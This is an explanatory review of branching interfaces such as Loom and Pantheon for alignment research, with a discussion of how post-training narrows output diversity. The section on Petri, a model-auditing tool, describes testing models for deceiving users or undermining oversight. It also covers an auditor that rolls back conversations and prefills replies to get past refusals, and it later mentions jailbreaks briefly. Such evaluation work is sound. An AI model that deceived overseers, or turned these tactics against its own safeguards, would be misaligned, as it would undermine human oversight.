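Selecting from even a moderate number of samples takes a lot of reading. Someone who chooses among eight 100-token passages twenty times reads 16,000 tokens, or roughly 12,000 words, to keep about 1,500 words. *The Compleat Cybornaut* warned that the human could become a bottleneck without good tools, and this reading is one way that happens. The reading is also wasted if the samples are all alike, which is a reason to prefer base models, since post-training tends to reduce variety.

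### Showing the model's probabilities

Eight samples show only a few of the ways a text could continue, while the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Loom can display some of these probabilities. It colours each token by the probability the model assigned to it, and the user can step through the alternatives to any token and swap one in. Another view, the "block multiverse", draws possible continuations as blocks, and clicking on a block zooms in on what could follow it. If the user enters the real continuation of a text, Loom marks its blocks in black. A researcher could use this to see where a published argument continued in a way to which the model assigned a low probability.

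Probabilities can also help a program decide where to branch. Reynolds and McDonell point out that branching at fixed intervals works badly, because the model is often more than 99 per cent sure of the next token and any alternative would be incoherent. In their "adaptive branching", the program collects different next tokens until their combined probability reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a token at 99 per cent gives a single branch, while tokens at 40, 25, 15 and 12 per cent give four. The resulting tree runs straight where the next words are nearly certain and forks where the text could go several ways.

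A later program, *logitloom* (2025), builds such trees token by token for both base and post-trained models. The user sets the tree's depth in tokens and the maximum number of children per node. Working token by token is useful for examining a model at a particular point in a text, but less convenient for writing, because a few tokens rarely contain enough of an argument to judge.

*Cyborgism* also proposes displays based on the model's internal workings. One would use the logit lens, an interpretability technique. A language model passes text through a stack of layers and turns the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies this final step to earlier layers, which gives a prediction at each one. If the prediction hardly changes after the first few layers, it was probably easy. A second display would show attention patterns, meaning which earlier tokens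 the model draws on for a prediction. If it draws only on the last sentence or two, the user might suspect that it has lost track of the earlier text. Kees also suggests having a smaller, cheaper model search ahead and estimate what the likely continuations have in common.

Kees offers these displays as ideas to develop and reports no trials with users. They could also mislead researchers. A model might settle very quickly on a common mistake, so an easy prediction may show only that many people have written the same thing. Attention to an earlier passage doesn't show that the model has used it correctly. Testing whether these signals help would require comparing researchers' choices with and without them.

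### Pantheon and the "live" interfaces

In July 2024 the cyborgism project released Pantheon, a tool that nearly reverses janus's practice on Loom, because the human writes all of the main text. *Pantheon Interface* describes how the user types a stream of short thoughts and AI characters called daemons reply with comments and questions. The user is meant to keep writing without waiting for them. The model thus prompts the person, whereas in most AI apps a person prompts a model to do useful mental work.

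A daemon is a set of instructions for a chat model. By default, the first instruction is to write a long list of possible comments, and later ones narrow the list down to one, so the model both generates the comments and selects among them. Users can click on a comment to see every step that led to it. They can also rewrite the instructions, branch their own stream of thought when it reaches a dead end, or start a new section that hides earlier thoughts from the daemons.

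Pantheon's developers had wanted base models to play a much larger part. They wrote prompts that produced base-model characters with interesting personalities, but the characters produced nonsense when given the user's text, because it looked nothing like the prompt. In the released version, a base model only predicts the user's next thought. The developers call Loom "LLM-centered" because the user has to adapt to the model, and Pantheon "human-centered" because the model has to adapt to the user. Their trouble with base models suggests that Loom users have to adapt partly because base models are hard to use any other way.

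The developers found Pantheon especially useful for getting past an empty page and for keeping a train of thought going. Seven people gave them feedback before the release. One early user looked through the steps behind the comments and often preferred questions that the daemon had discarded. A developer had noticed the same problem and explained that the instructions favoured surprising comments to stop daemons from repeating themselves, which also removed obvious but useful ones. A Loom user who disagrees with a choice can pick another passage, but a Pantheon user has to look for what the model has already discarded. The developers had no particular use in mind for the tool and didn't measure whether it helped anyone's research.

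The researcher Sahil has a broader idea of what AI interfaces could become. The AI Alignment Forum lists Sahil's *Live Machinery* and *Live Theory* posts under its *Cyborgism* tag. *An Introduction to Live Interop* illustrates the usual way of building things with LEGO. The same brick can go into a wall or a car, but a person has to work out where each one goes. Sahil imagines a near future in which AI is only mildly creative but cheap and present everywhere. It could then create structure to suit each situation as it arises, and people would no longer need to agree on a shared format beforehand.

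Two research groups might keep different notes on their failed experiments. Today somebody would design a common form and persuade both groups to fill it in. With a live interface, an AI system could rearrange either group's notes whenever a member of the other group needed them. The user would have fewer passages to choose among, but the model would make many small decisions about what is relevant. Sahil presents *Live Machinery* as a design philosophy and supports it with arguments about future software rather than results from users.

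### Other branching tools

Loom itself has remained a tool for enthusiasts. Its code page describes it as experimental, unstable and poorly documented. Its page on the index site SourcePulse shows 1,347 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like.

An easier-to-use version of Loom came out in May 2023 as a plugin for Obsidian, a note-taking program. The user presses a key combination at any point in a note, and the plugin generates a set number of continuations and adds them to a tree at the side. The download page for celeste's *Loom* (2023) lists 59 versions and 6,302 downloads, nine of them in the most recent week. The download count includes people who tried the plugin only once, and neither downloads nor stars show how many alignment researchers use such tools or how much the tools help them.

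Others have adopted the idea as a general way to talk to language models. *OpenLoom*, a proposed common standard for such programs, credits Reynolds and McDonell with introducing the interface and applies it to chat, where users can start a new branch from any message. The data scientist Eric Ma built a similar tool, *Canvas Chat*, over the Christmas break of 2025 with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 (Ma, 2025). It lays out conversations on a large canvas, where the user can highlight a phrase and branch from it, or select several branches and have the model merge them into one answer.

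Merging branches reduces the reading but can shift the steering from the writer to a model. Reynolds and McDonell let a node have several parents, and the writer decided how to combine two branches. In Canvas Chat, a post-trained model writes the synthesis and so selects what to keep from each branch. Ma announced the tool within days of building it, when there was little evidence from other users.

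### Rollback in model auditing

Branching has become most firmly established in alignment research that uses AI agents, the approach that cyborgism was meant to avoid. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Petri, a program that tests models for behaviour such as deceiving users or undermining human oversight. The researcher first writes seed instructions, which are short descriptions of what to test (Anthropic, *Petri*, 2025). An auditor model then holds conversations with the target model, inventing whatever documents and tools the scenario needs. A judge model scores the transcripts, and the researcher reads the most interesting ones.

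The auditor can roll a conversation back to an earlier point and try something else, much as a Loom user returns to an earlier node. At first it rarely did. When the target refused a request, the auditor reworded it slightly or applied more pressure, and usually got another refusal. The developers had to change its instructions to encourage it to roll back earlier and more strategically. They also built a viewer that shows the branches side by side, because a single long list of messages made it hard to see where the conversation had split.

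One of their experiments uses branching as a controlled test. The auditor asks the target a logic question and records its reasoning and answer. It then alters the reasoning to point to the opposite answer, rolls the conversation back, and asks again with the altered reasoning already in place. If the answer stays the same, the target was probably not relying on its written reasoning. The models ignored the altered reasoning more often on easier questions. The team took more than an afternoon to build an earlier version from scratch and about 15 minutes to recreate it with Petri, though some of the time saved may come from having done it before.

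There is much better evidence of people using Petri than any of the cyborgism tools. Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions in the first release, and has since used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, is a collaboration with a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. It has more than 170 seed instructions and turns rollback on by default.

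However, this is evidence for automated branching, in which a model selects where to go back and what to try next, while a human still makes the larger choices. The developers found that 2025 models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios or research directions, and advised keeping a person involved to set goals, pick good seeds, and correct the model's suggestions.

Neither Anthropic's account of Petri nor Meridian Labs' documentation credits Loom. The developers may well have thought of the feature on their own, since anyone who stores a conversation as a list of messages can delete the last few and continue from there. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that cyborgism influenced the field.

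According to Meridian Labs' documentation, many frontier models no longer allow prefilling, which means writing the beginning of a model's reply and having the model continue it. Petri's auditor can prefill the target's replies, but Meridian Labs now leaves this off by default because of the restriction. The restriction also makes Loom-style work harder on these models. A user can still go back to an earlier message and sample again, but can't delete the end of the model's reply, type half a sentence and have the model carry on from there.

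## Why the method prefers base models

Choosing among samples can steer a model only if the samples differ. Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of continuing a discussion in one particular way. Eight samples will then all continue it that way about two times in three, since 0.95⁸ is about 0.66.

In *Cyborgism*, janus gives two reasons for using base models almost exclusively: the need for variety, and the fact that post-training fits a model to the situation of an assistant answering a user, which most of janus's uses fall outside. In the same post, Kees makes the stronger claim that fine-tuning and RLHF often collapse a model's abilities and gradually make it more goal-directed. In early 2023, the evidence for a collapse came largely from people's experience with a few OpenAI models. Later measurements mostly support janus's claim about variety, but give less support to the idea that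 a more varied model is more useful.

### How rewards narrow the output

In RLHF, developers usually train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and its score for an answer is the reward. If training did nothing but maximize the reward, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the move by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the texts that the new model writes. Training then looks for the probabilities p that maximize

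average reward − b × KL(p, p₀),

and the best possible p is

p(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z.

Here y is a continuation, p₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, r(y) is its reward, and b sets the strength of the penalty. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. No other p does better, because the objective equals b log Z minus b times the KL divergence of p from the distribution in the formula, and that divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

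Each continuation's old probability is thus multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The table shows the effect on four continuations that start out equally likely. Entropy is the average information in one sample.

| Continuation | Reward | Before training | After, with b = 2 | After, with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 25% | 10.2% | 0.2% |
| B | 1 | 25% | 16.7% | 1.6% |
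| C | 2 | 25% | 27.6% | 11.7% |
| D | 3 | 25% | 45.5% | 86.5% |
| Entropy | | 2 bits | 1.80 bits | 0.66 bits |

If a researcher needs objection B, the chance of finding it among eight samples falls from 90 per cent to 12 per cent when b is 0.5. The penalty still preserves some variety, because without it every sample would be D.

Narrowing does no harm if the reward measures what the researcher wants, since it saves them from reading A. But the people who judge answers may have different preferences from the researcher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias", in which annotators systematically prefer familiar text to novel text. A reward based on those preferences would make the model less likely to produce an unusual idea about alignment, simply because it is unusual.

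Like rewards, supervised fine-tuning can make a model's answers less varied. Developers train the model to imitate a chosen set of good answers, and if those answers resemble one another, the model's will too.

### The mode-collapse post and its correction

The best-known early account of this narrowing is janus's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022). The term "mode collapse" comes from an older kind of image generator that sometimes produced only a few types of picture. janus compared davinci with text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

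When janus asked whether bugs are real, davinci's replies varied widely. text-davinci-002 replied almost identically each time, even at temperature 1, that there was no one answer, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99 per cent. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. A quite different prompt often changed text-davinci-002's most likely number, but that number still had a probability of roughly 10 to 70 per cent.

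Raising the temperature made nonsense likely before it made reasonable alternatives likely. At 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they became incoherent.

Most seriously for Loom users, when janus changed the answer partway through, the text usually explained the change and then drifted back to the same ending, once word for word. janus called such endings attractors and found nothing like them in the base model. A user who runs into one can do little to change the ending by choosing among continuations, and typing half a sentence may not help either.

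The post also repeats an anecdote from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. A team there had accidentally overtrained a model on a reward for positive sentiment, and the model ended up describing a wedding party no matter what story it was given to continue. At least once, it broke off the story and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

janus's original title blamed RLHF. Eleven days later janus published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF at all. OpenAI later explained that it had used supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that labellers had given the top score of 7 out of 7. OpenAI had presented its instruction-following models as products of RLHF, and only a side note mentioned a "similar but slightly different" method. janus had discussed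 the supposed effects of RLHF with dozens of people for months without anyone objecting, and apologized for helping to spread the mistake.

The observations still held after the correction, but they no longer had an explanation. RLHF could still have contributed indirectly. According to Jan Leike of OpenAI, the top-rated outputs came from a mix of earlier trained models, with few or none from base models. If some of those earlier trained models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 might have picked up their behavior, but Leike didn't say how OpenAI had trained them.

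In March 2023, other researchers at Conjecture tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) reports that the preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's next-token entropy wasn't consistently higher than that of the trained models. The researchers also repeated one of janus's other examples, a story about a lawyer for a chatbot in which text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator leave. The base model, davinci, also made the narrator leave in six of ten attempts, but they sampled it at a temperature of 0.3, and a low temperature reduces variety in any model.

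A commenter replied that next-token entropy was the wrong measure, because a model can word each sentence in many ways and still end every story at a wedding. The commenter had found that text-davinci-003 wrote much less varied poetry than text-davinci-002, and suggested comparing the meanings of whole texts.

### Measurements since 2025

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with versions made by four post-training recipes. They collected 1,500 random integers between 0 and 10 from each model. The base models' numbers were not perfectly uniform, but the post-trained models' numbers were about ten or more times further from uniform, mainly because they included too many 7s.

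The models also played hide and seek against a program that knew how likely they were to choose each spot and always searched the most likely one. A perfectly random player would win about 86 per cent of rounds. The larger base model won 75.5 per cent, and the post-trained versions won between 31 and 53 per cent. In a small contest with human judges, base models wrote the most original poems, while post-trained models tended to write more pleasant ones. The games measure unpredictability cleanly, but a researcher gains little from unpredictability itself, so the poems are closer to what cyborgism needs.

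In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much output diversity was lost at each stage of training. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. Olmo 3 is an open family of models whose developers released a copy from every stage. For each prompt, they generated 16 outputs and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage. Preference training here means direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

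| Training route | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons in writing before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came before reinforcement learning, which fits janus's correction. In the Think route, fine-tuning on the outputs of just two teacher models removed 62 per cent of the variety. Fine-tuning on the Instruct examples, which came from a broader mix of sources, restored part of what was lost. Reinforcement learning may still remove more variety in other cases, since its effect depends on the reward and on how much variety is left.

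The results also support the commenter who wanted to compare meanings. On story prompts, the Think model's stories became more varied in wording (from 0.23 to 0.80 on the scale that Karouzos and colleagues used) but more similar in meaning (the average distance between them fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

Karouzos and colleagues also estimate how many distinct outputs the 16 samples amount to. Across all tasks, the number fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the post-trained models. If the distinct outputs were equally likely, choosing among them would supply about 1.8 bits before post-training and 0.8 bits after. For stories, the number fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. These figures may understate the base model's variety, because the team sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, but the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model.

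The Think model's variety also fell sharply, by 78 per cent, in conversations about contested topics. This is worrying for alignment, where researchers disagree about basic assumptions, but the measure can't show whether any viewpoints disappeared, or which ones.

### More variety or more usable ideas

In the same experiment, a language model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more varied ones in more than 97 per cent of comparisons. RL-Zero, which kept nearly all of that variety, did no better than the base model.

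On a set of school maths problems, the base model was right 56 per cent of the time and the Think model 93 per cent. But when each model had 16 attempts at each problem, all of them solved between 94 and 97 per cent of the problems at least once. Someone who can recognize a correct answer therefore loses little by using the base model, apart from the time spent reading more attempts. Alignment ideas are much harder to check than school maths, so a researcher is more likely to miss a good one.

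In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that variety is worth counting only among outputs good enough to use. Their measure for programs, effective semantic diversity, is the number of distinct behaviours among the working programs, divided by the number of programs generated. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which eight run and all eight behave differently. It scores 8/32, or 25 per cent. If a post-trained model also writes 32, and 28 run but show only 14 distinct behaviours, it scores 14/32, or about 44 per cent, even though half of its working programs are duplicates.

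Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. They used 100 story prompts and 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 programs per task. Post-trained models had higher effective diversity than base models on both stories and programs. Among working programs, models trained on preferences produced more duplicates than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but they produced so many more working programs that their effective diversity was still higher.

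This is a strong objection to choosing a base model for its variety, because the experiment measures roughly what a Loom user gets for each passage read. But its standard for quality was far below "worth a researcher's time", since a program passed if it ran and returned something on every test, and a language model graded the stories. The team also used standard prompts, while janus builds up a long document that keeps a base model on course. Skilled users may get a larger share of usable text from a base model than the experiment suggests.

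Base models might have the advantage again when the number of samples is very large. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that base models overtake models trained by reinforcement learning when both get enough attempts. A program can check thousands of attempts, but a person reading paragraphs usually gets through only a handful. High variance is therefore most valuable when a program selects the samples, whereas in cyborgism a human selects them.

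### Getting variety back

Users can recover some variety by asking for it. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers at once with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this did about as well as asking for many answers without the probabilities, and sometimes worse. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers to simple questions, coverage was 92.8 per cent without probabilities and 87.2 per cent with them.

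A list helps because the model has its earlier answers in its context and can avoid repeating them, which it can't do when each sample is generated separately. Pantheon's daemons already use this list approach. List items are usually short, though, while a branch in Loom can run for pages.

A second approach, described in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), uses a router to switch between a base model and a post-trained one. On a test of novelty, this pair scored higher than a pair of post-trained models that used the same routing rule. It also wrote long stories with more varied turning points than a post-trained model alone, at comparable quality. A Loom user could do something similar by hand, sampling new directions from a base model and having a post-trained model develop the chosen one.

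Developers can also change the model itself. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) describes a way to adjust a trained model's weights. On a divergent-thinking test in which models list unrelated words, each model's ten most common words made up 25.5 per cent of its output on average. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common in all three model families. The adjustment lowered the ten-word share by 10.2 percentage points. *PRISM* (2026) lists newer forms of reinforcement learning that reward rare outcomes or differences in meaning. If these methods spread, future models may lose less variety in post-training.

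### Access and "base model mode"

janus's preferred models did not stay available for long. In March 2023, a month after *Cyborgism* appeared, commenters on the Conjecture test reported that OpenAI was withdrawing code-davinci-002 and would not offer the GPT-4 base model through its programming interface. The most powerful base model they could still point to was Meta's leaked LLaMA.

Open releases have since made access more reliable, because a company can't take back a model that people have downloaded. Researchers can run the Llama 3.1 base models on their own machines, and West and Potts fitted the 70-billion-parameter version onto four workstation graphics cards by storing its weights at lower precision. Olmo 3 is even more useful for studying post-training, because its developers also published the training data.

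These base models are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. The experiments above mostly compare a base model with post-trained versions of itself, so the models start with the same knowledge. But a researcher usually chooses between a modest base model and a far more capable post-trained system, so the gain in variety has to make up for a large loss of ability.

janus has suggested a way around this choice. According to janus, suitable prompts can put post-trained models such as Claude into a "base model mode", in which they go back to behaving much like base models. An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet described experiments with this mode in a comment on *Simulators*, and janus vouched for the comment. The agent had called another copy of itself with a prompt template meant to bring out text like a base model's. A moderator of the forum later wrote that the comment resembled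 many submissions the site rejects, and had not checked whether the agent really ran the experiments.

The idea is plausible for some prompts. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus found that questions and instructions were especially likely to cause collapse. When the prompt imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002 produced more evenly spread random numbers than davinci did. janus also noticed that most reasonable words still ranked near the top of the model's predictions even when their probabilities had shrunk almost to zero, so post-training had not erased them.

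Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic and conclude that changes at the sampling stage alone can't restore the lost variety. But the only such change they tried was stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning before answering, which is very different from giving a model a prompt that imitates an unfinished document. A proper test of janus's claim would compare a prompted post-trained model with its own base version on the variety and quality of long texts. Text that looks strange or unlike an assistant's isn't enough evidence, because a post-trained model can imitate strangeness in the same way every time.

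### When a base model is still worth using

The preference for base models no longer holds as a general rule. A researcher who wants several workable objections to a draft, and has time to read ten, will probably do better asking a strong post-trained model for a list. A base model is still a reasonable choice for long, branching exploration, where the user wants small edits to change the direction and can tolerate many bad passages. It can also provide a second opinion when a post-trained model keeps giving the same answer. None of these experiments had people steer a model through an alignment problem, so the evidence for the advantage in exploration comes mostly from the experience of users like janus.

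Kees's other reason for leaving simulators as they are was to avoid building agents, and a model's variety is little evidence of whether it is an agent. RL-Zero kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety even though it was trained using scores for the results of what it wrote. A post-trained model with its variety restored could therefore still pursue goals, and a researcher who avoids agents for safety would have the same reason to avoid that model.

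## How long interaction is meant to build tacit knowledge of models

Much of the case for base models rests on what experienced users say they can do with them. janus believes these users have tacit knowledge of language models, meaning skill or understanding they can use but can't fully put into words. On this view, a researcher learns how these systems behave through months of practice on Loom, and that knowledge is worth more than the text the sessions produce.

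### Polanyi's account

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), begins with skills such as cycling. People can ride well with no idea how they keep their balance, or even with an entirely wrong one.

Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two ways of knowing. People know a thing focally when they attend to it, and subsidiarily when they rely on it to attend to something else. Someone who recognizes a friend attends to the person and relies on the eyes, the chin and the walk, without being able to list the details that make the friend recognizable. Knowledge is tacit to the extent that people can't say which details they rely on. They also can't attend fully to a detail while relying on it, so a batsman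 who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke.

Learning to use a tool works the same way. A blindfolded person picking up a stick for the first time feels it jerk against the hand, but with practice stops noticing the jerks and feels the far end knocking against objects. Kees hopes an operator can similarly learn to steer GPT "as if it were a part of their own cognition". A beginner would look at the wording of the prompt, while an experienced user would attend to the argument and sense from a few words that the document was turning into a parody.

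If the skill is tacit, written instructions won't be enough to train alignment researchers. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but Polanyi calls this knowledge useless until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. A library of good prompts would likewise leave out part of what its makers know. Studying the parts of a skill separately can still help, as long as the learner then puts them back together. Loom's colouring of tokens by probability might therefore be more useful in exercises than throughout a session.

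Polanyi also describes an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary that bears on how far to trust such knowledge. They briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some with an electric shock. The participants came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. In another experiment, people who saw a smiling face too briefly to identify it then perceived unsmiling faces as smiling slightly.

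An experienced user of a language model may have accurate expectations despite a wrong theory of the model, or long exposure may have shifted the expectations themselves. To find out which has happened, someone has to compare the user's predictions with what the model does, because calling the knowledge tacit doesn't settle the question.

### Learning from a tree of samples

*Cyborgism* says that Loom helps users develop an intuition for the model by giving them a sparse sampling of its possible continuations. It doesn't set out a course of exercises, but the learning it describes amounts to a loop. Suppose a researcher has written the opening of an interview with an engineer about AI safety:

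1. The researcher predicts that the engineer will go on to list risks in nearly every continuation.
2. The researcher generates eight. In five of them the engineer lists risks, and in three the text turns into a journalist's description of the engineer's office.
3. The researcher asks what could have caused this, and suspects the first line, which resembles the opening of a magazine profile.
4. The researcher replaces that line with a plain transcript heading, predicts the result and generates eight more.

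If the office disappears, the researcher has learned something about how this model identifies a document. The researcher has to make the prediction before reading the samples, because almost any continuation seems natural in hindsight. Loom does not require users to make predictions.

An ordinary chat shows only one reply to each message, so a user learns much less about the model from it. Polanyi describes how Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, identified his accomplice. Fuchs hesitated over photographs of the suspect and recognized him only in a film of him walking about. Similarly, a single reply shows one thing the model can do, but not how its behaviour varies.

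If a model never does something in n independent samples from the same prompt, a user can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any true rate above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a limit that falls as n grows.

| Samples without the behaviour | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

One reply is almost no evidence of what the model won't do. Eight replies can still miss a behaviour that occurs almost a third of the time, so even Loom users need to be careful about claiming that the model never does something.

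Taking several samples also helps a user judge whether an edit had an effect or the difference arose by chance. Suppose one of eight continuations raises an objection before an edit, and six of eight do afterwards. If the edit made no difference, splitting the sixteen continuations at random into two sets of eight would put six or more of the seven objections in the second set only about 2 per cent of the time. If the user took just one sample from each prompt, and the chance of an objection stayed at seven in sixteen, the edit would still appear to help about one time in four.

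This reasoning works for samples that the user reads at a fixed point, but less well for a long session, because the user has chosen which passages to continue. Someone who always extends the strangest passage will spend months reading strange documents and may conclude that the model is strange. They have learned something real, but only about how the model behaves after that kind of text, which is a small and unusual part of its range.

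People can also see more in a tree than it contains. One reader of janus's earlier writing on the multiverse picture pointed out that a chess program also faces an enormous tree of possible games, and worried that the picture appeals to people mostly because they can read so much into text. The loop is a partial safeguard, since a prediction can fail even when the passage is beautiful.

The feedback also covers only predictions of the model's text. A user sees within seconds whether the model wrote what they expected, but whether a proposed alignment method would work may stay unknown for years. Practice can therefore make someone good at predicting a model's text without making them any better at judging the ideas in it.

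### The advantage janus claims

janus is candid that GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research. The appendix to *Cyborgism* claims indirect benefits instead, which janus sums up as "alpha", an investor's word for returns above those of the market. By this janus means knowing things about AI that other people don't yet know. Long interaction gave janus a better model of how language models work, and janus believes that this makes it easier to anticipate later developments and plan for them.

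The appendix also calls cyborgs "the most powerful human overseers". The argument is that people can notice an anomaly only if it violates an expectation they already had. Someone who has read a few replies from a model has such vague expectations that almost nothing surprises them, while someone who has spent thousands of hours with it has definite expectations and notices when the text departs from them.

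The argument is sound, and a mechanic who hears a fault in an engine is a familiar example. But users can notice a behaviour only if it occurs while they are reading. Suppose a user reads 1,000 short passages a day, which takes about five hours, and continues for six months. If a dangerous behaviour occurs once in a million passages, the chance of seeing it is about 16 per cent. A program can check far more text, but only for behaviours that somebody has specified. Human familiarity is therefore most useful for deciding what a program should search for next.

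janus expects the skill to carry over to stronger models because it doesn't depend mostly on GPT-3's temporary weaknesses. This was a prediction about the future in 2023, and the later history is mixed. Post-training gave models stable personalities that earlier practice on base models had not prepared anyone for. janus's recent work has mostly dealt with the personalities and welfare of chat models, and some of the older ideas no longer fit them well.

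Kees concedes in the main text that much of the evidence for cyborgism is anecdotal. *Cyborgism* doesn't report how accurately experienced users predict a model's text, or whether they do better than beginners. janus instead offers a record of things noticed early.

### Four claimed discoveries

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. A model that answers 17 × 24 immediately has to produce 408 without any working. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, those numbers become part of the text, and it only has to add them. janus reports having written about the technique, and why it works, in 2020, two years before most people recognized its value.

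The technique has held up very well. Developers now train models to reason in writing before they answer, as the Think versions of Olmo 3 do. *Cyborgism* says that other people who spent a lot of time with GPT-3 also knew about the technique early. This weakens janus's claim to have found it first, but it supports the claim that long practice with models leads to discoveries, since several heavy users found something that most researchers had missed. It doesn't show that they needed Loom or deep tacit knowledge. They could explain the trick in a sentence, and anyone could then use it.

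janus attributes the ideas in *Simulators* to long exploration of GPT-3, though the model gave little direct help with writing the essay. Reynolds and McDonell described language models as generators of multiverses in February 2021, and the essay appeared in September 2022, so the ideas can be dated. Whether other people had reached them independently is less clear. Some alignment researchers were still trying to understand GPT as a kind of agent, but Conjecture's staff found that their more experienced colleagues already had good intuitions about it.

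A way of describing a system can't be confirmed the way a measurement can, but it may lead to claims that can. The theory implies that a wrong answer may reflect the document the prompt suggests rather than the model's ability. janus applied this idea to sorting a list and got a result that outsiders could repeat. GPT-3 did better than in OpenAI's published results when the prompt looked like a demonstration of Python's sorting function.

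Knowing that a base model can simulate many characters didn't let people staying at janus's group house in the summer of 2023 call up any character they liked. They found it hard to keep the base version of GPT-4 in the role of a truly helpful assistant. They also tried and failed to use it to predict share prices.

janus observed mode collapse, in which some trained models kept giving nearly the same answer, and the observation has held up in later measurements. OpenAI staff had also seen a trained model return repeatedly to the same scene. janus first attributed the behaviour to RLHF, which turned out to be wrong for the model in question. The episode resembles the experiment with the syllables because janus had learned to recognize the behaviour without knowing its cause.

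janus also claims to have noticed "emergent situational awareness at runtime", meaning that a model's text comes to reflect that a model is generating it, even though this isn't in the prompt. In *Cyborgism*, janus recalls that characters in GPT-3's stories kept working out the conditions of their own simulation. The main example is the character who described the Loom of Time.

The record is hard to interpret because it consists of passages that janus chose while steering the text. If 2 per cent of continuations hint that the story's world is artificial, ten paragraphs generated without selection have an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one hint. A user who reads twelve continuations at each of ten points has a 91 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and can then extend it. After that, the story is about an artificial world, and further hints become much more likely.

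As janus acknowledges, selection helped produce the Loom passage. The passage therefore shows that GPT-3 could write fluently about its own situation when a person encouraged it, but not how often it did so without encouragement. To measure that, someone would have to run a fixed set of ordinary stories without selecting among the outputs, and have readers who don't know the study's purpose count the cases.

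The 2020 observation is harder to test on later models. Their training data includes a great deal of text about language models, and developers train many of them to describe themselves as AI. A recent model that identifies itself correctly may be repeating what it learned, which is different from GPT-3 working it out from the oddness of its own text.

Chain-of-thought prompting is the best evidence of the four that heavy use can reveal something valuable early. The record as a whole still favours janus too much, because it lists what turned out well. A fair count would also include the hunches that failed, which is possible only if users write down their expectations beforehand.

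### The dispute over results

In 2026, people argued at length about this kind of work on LessWrong, the forum where Kees and janus had published *Cyborgism*. The argument was partly about whether long conversations with models distort people's judgement, and partly about what the supposed experts, known as "LLM whisperers", have to show for their skill.

One participant defended the group as unusually skilled at prompting, and said that janus had clearly developed original ideas about language models by spending so much time with them. Another commenter asked for something that would impress a person with less context. If these users understand models so well, the commenter asked, where are the programmers who get better software out of them, or the artists who get better pictures? The commenter had looked for examples, including in the group's chat channels, and had mostly found odd model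 outputs. To this commenter, the whole area had seemed to be a creative dead end in recent years.

The defender suggested that the group was very good at jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers have trained it to refuse. Another participant doubted this, arguing that good jailbreaks have to leave the model's performance intact, so developing them requires measuring the model's abilities. This participant had never seen the group do that. The defender couldn't find an example and accepted that this weakened the case.

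Others pointed to the less obvious skill of working out why a model fails for one person when it works for another. janus has argued that hostile users get worse results from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model released in 2026. This claim would be useful if true, and it is easy to test. A researcher could give the model the same hundred tasks in polite and hostile wording, assigned at random, and have a program mark the results.

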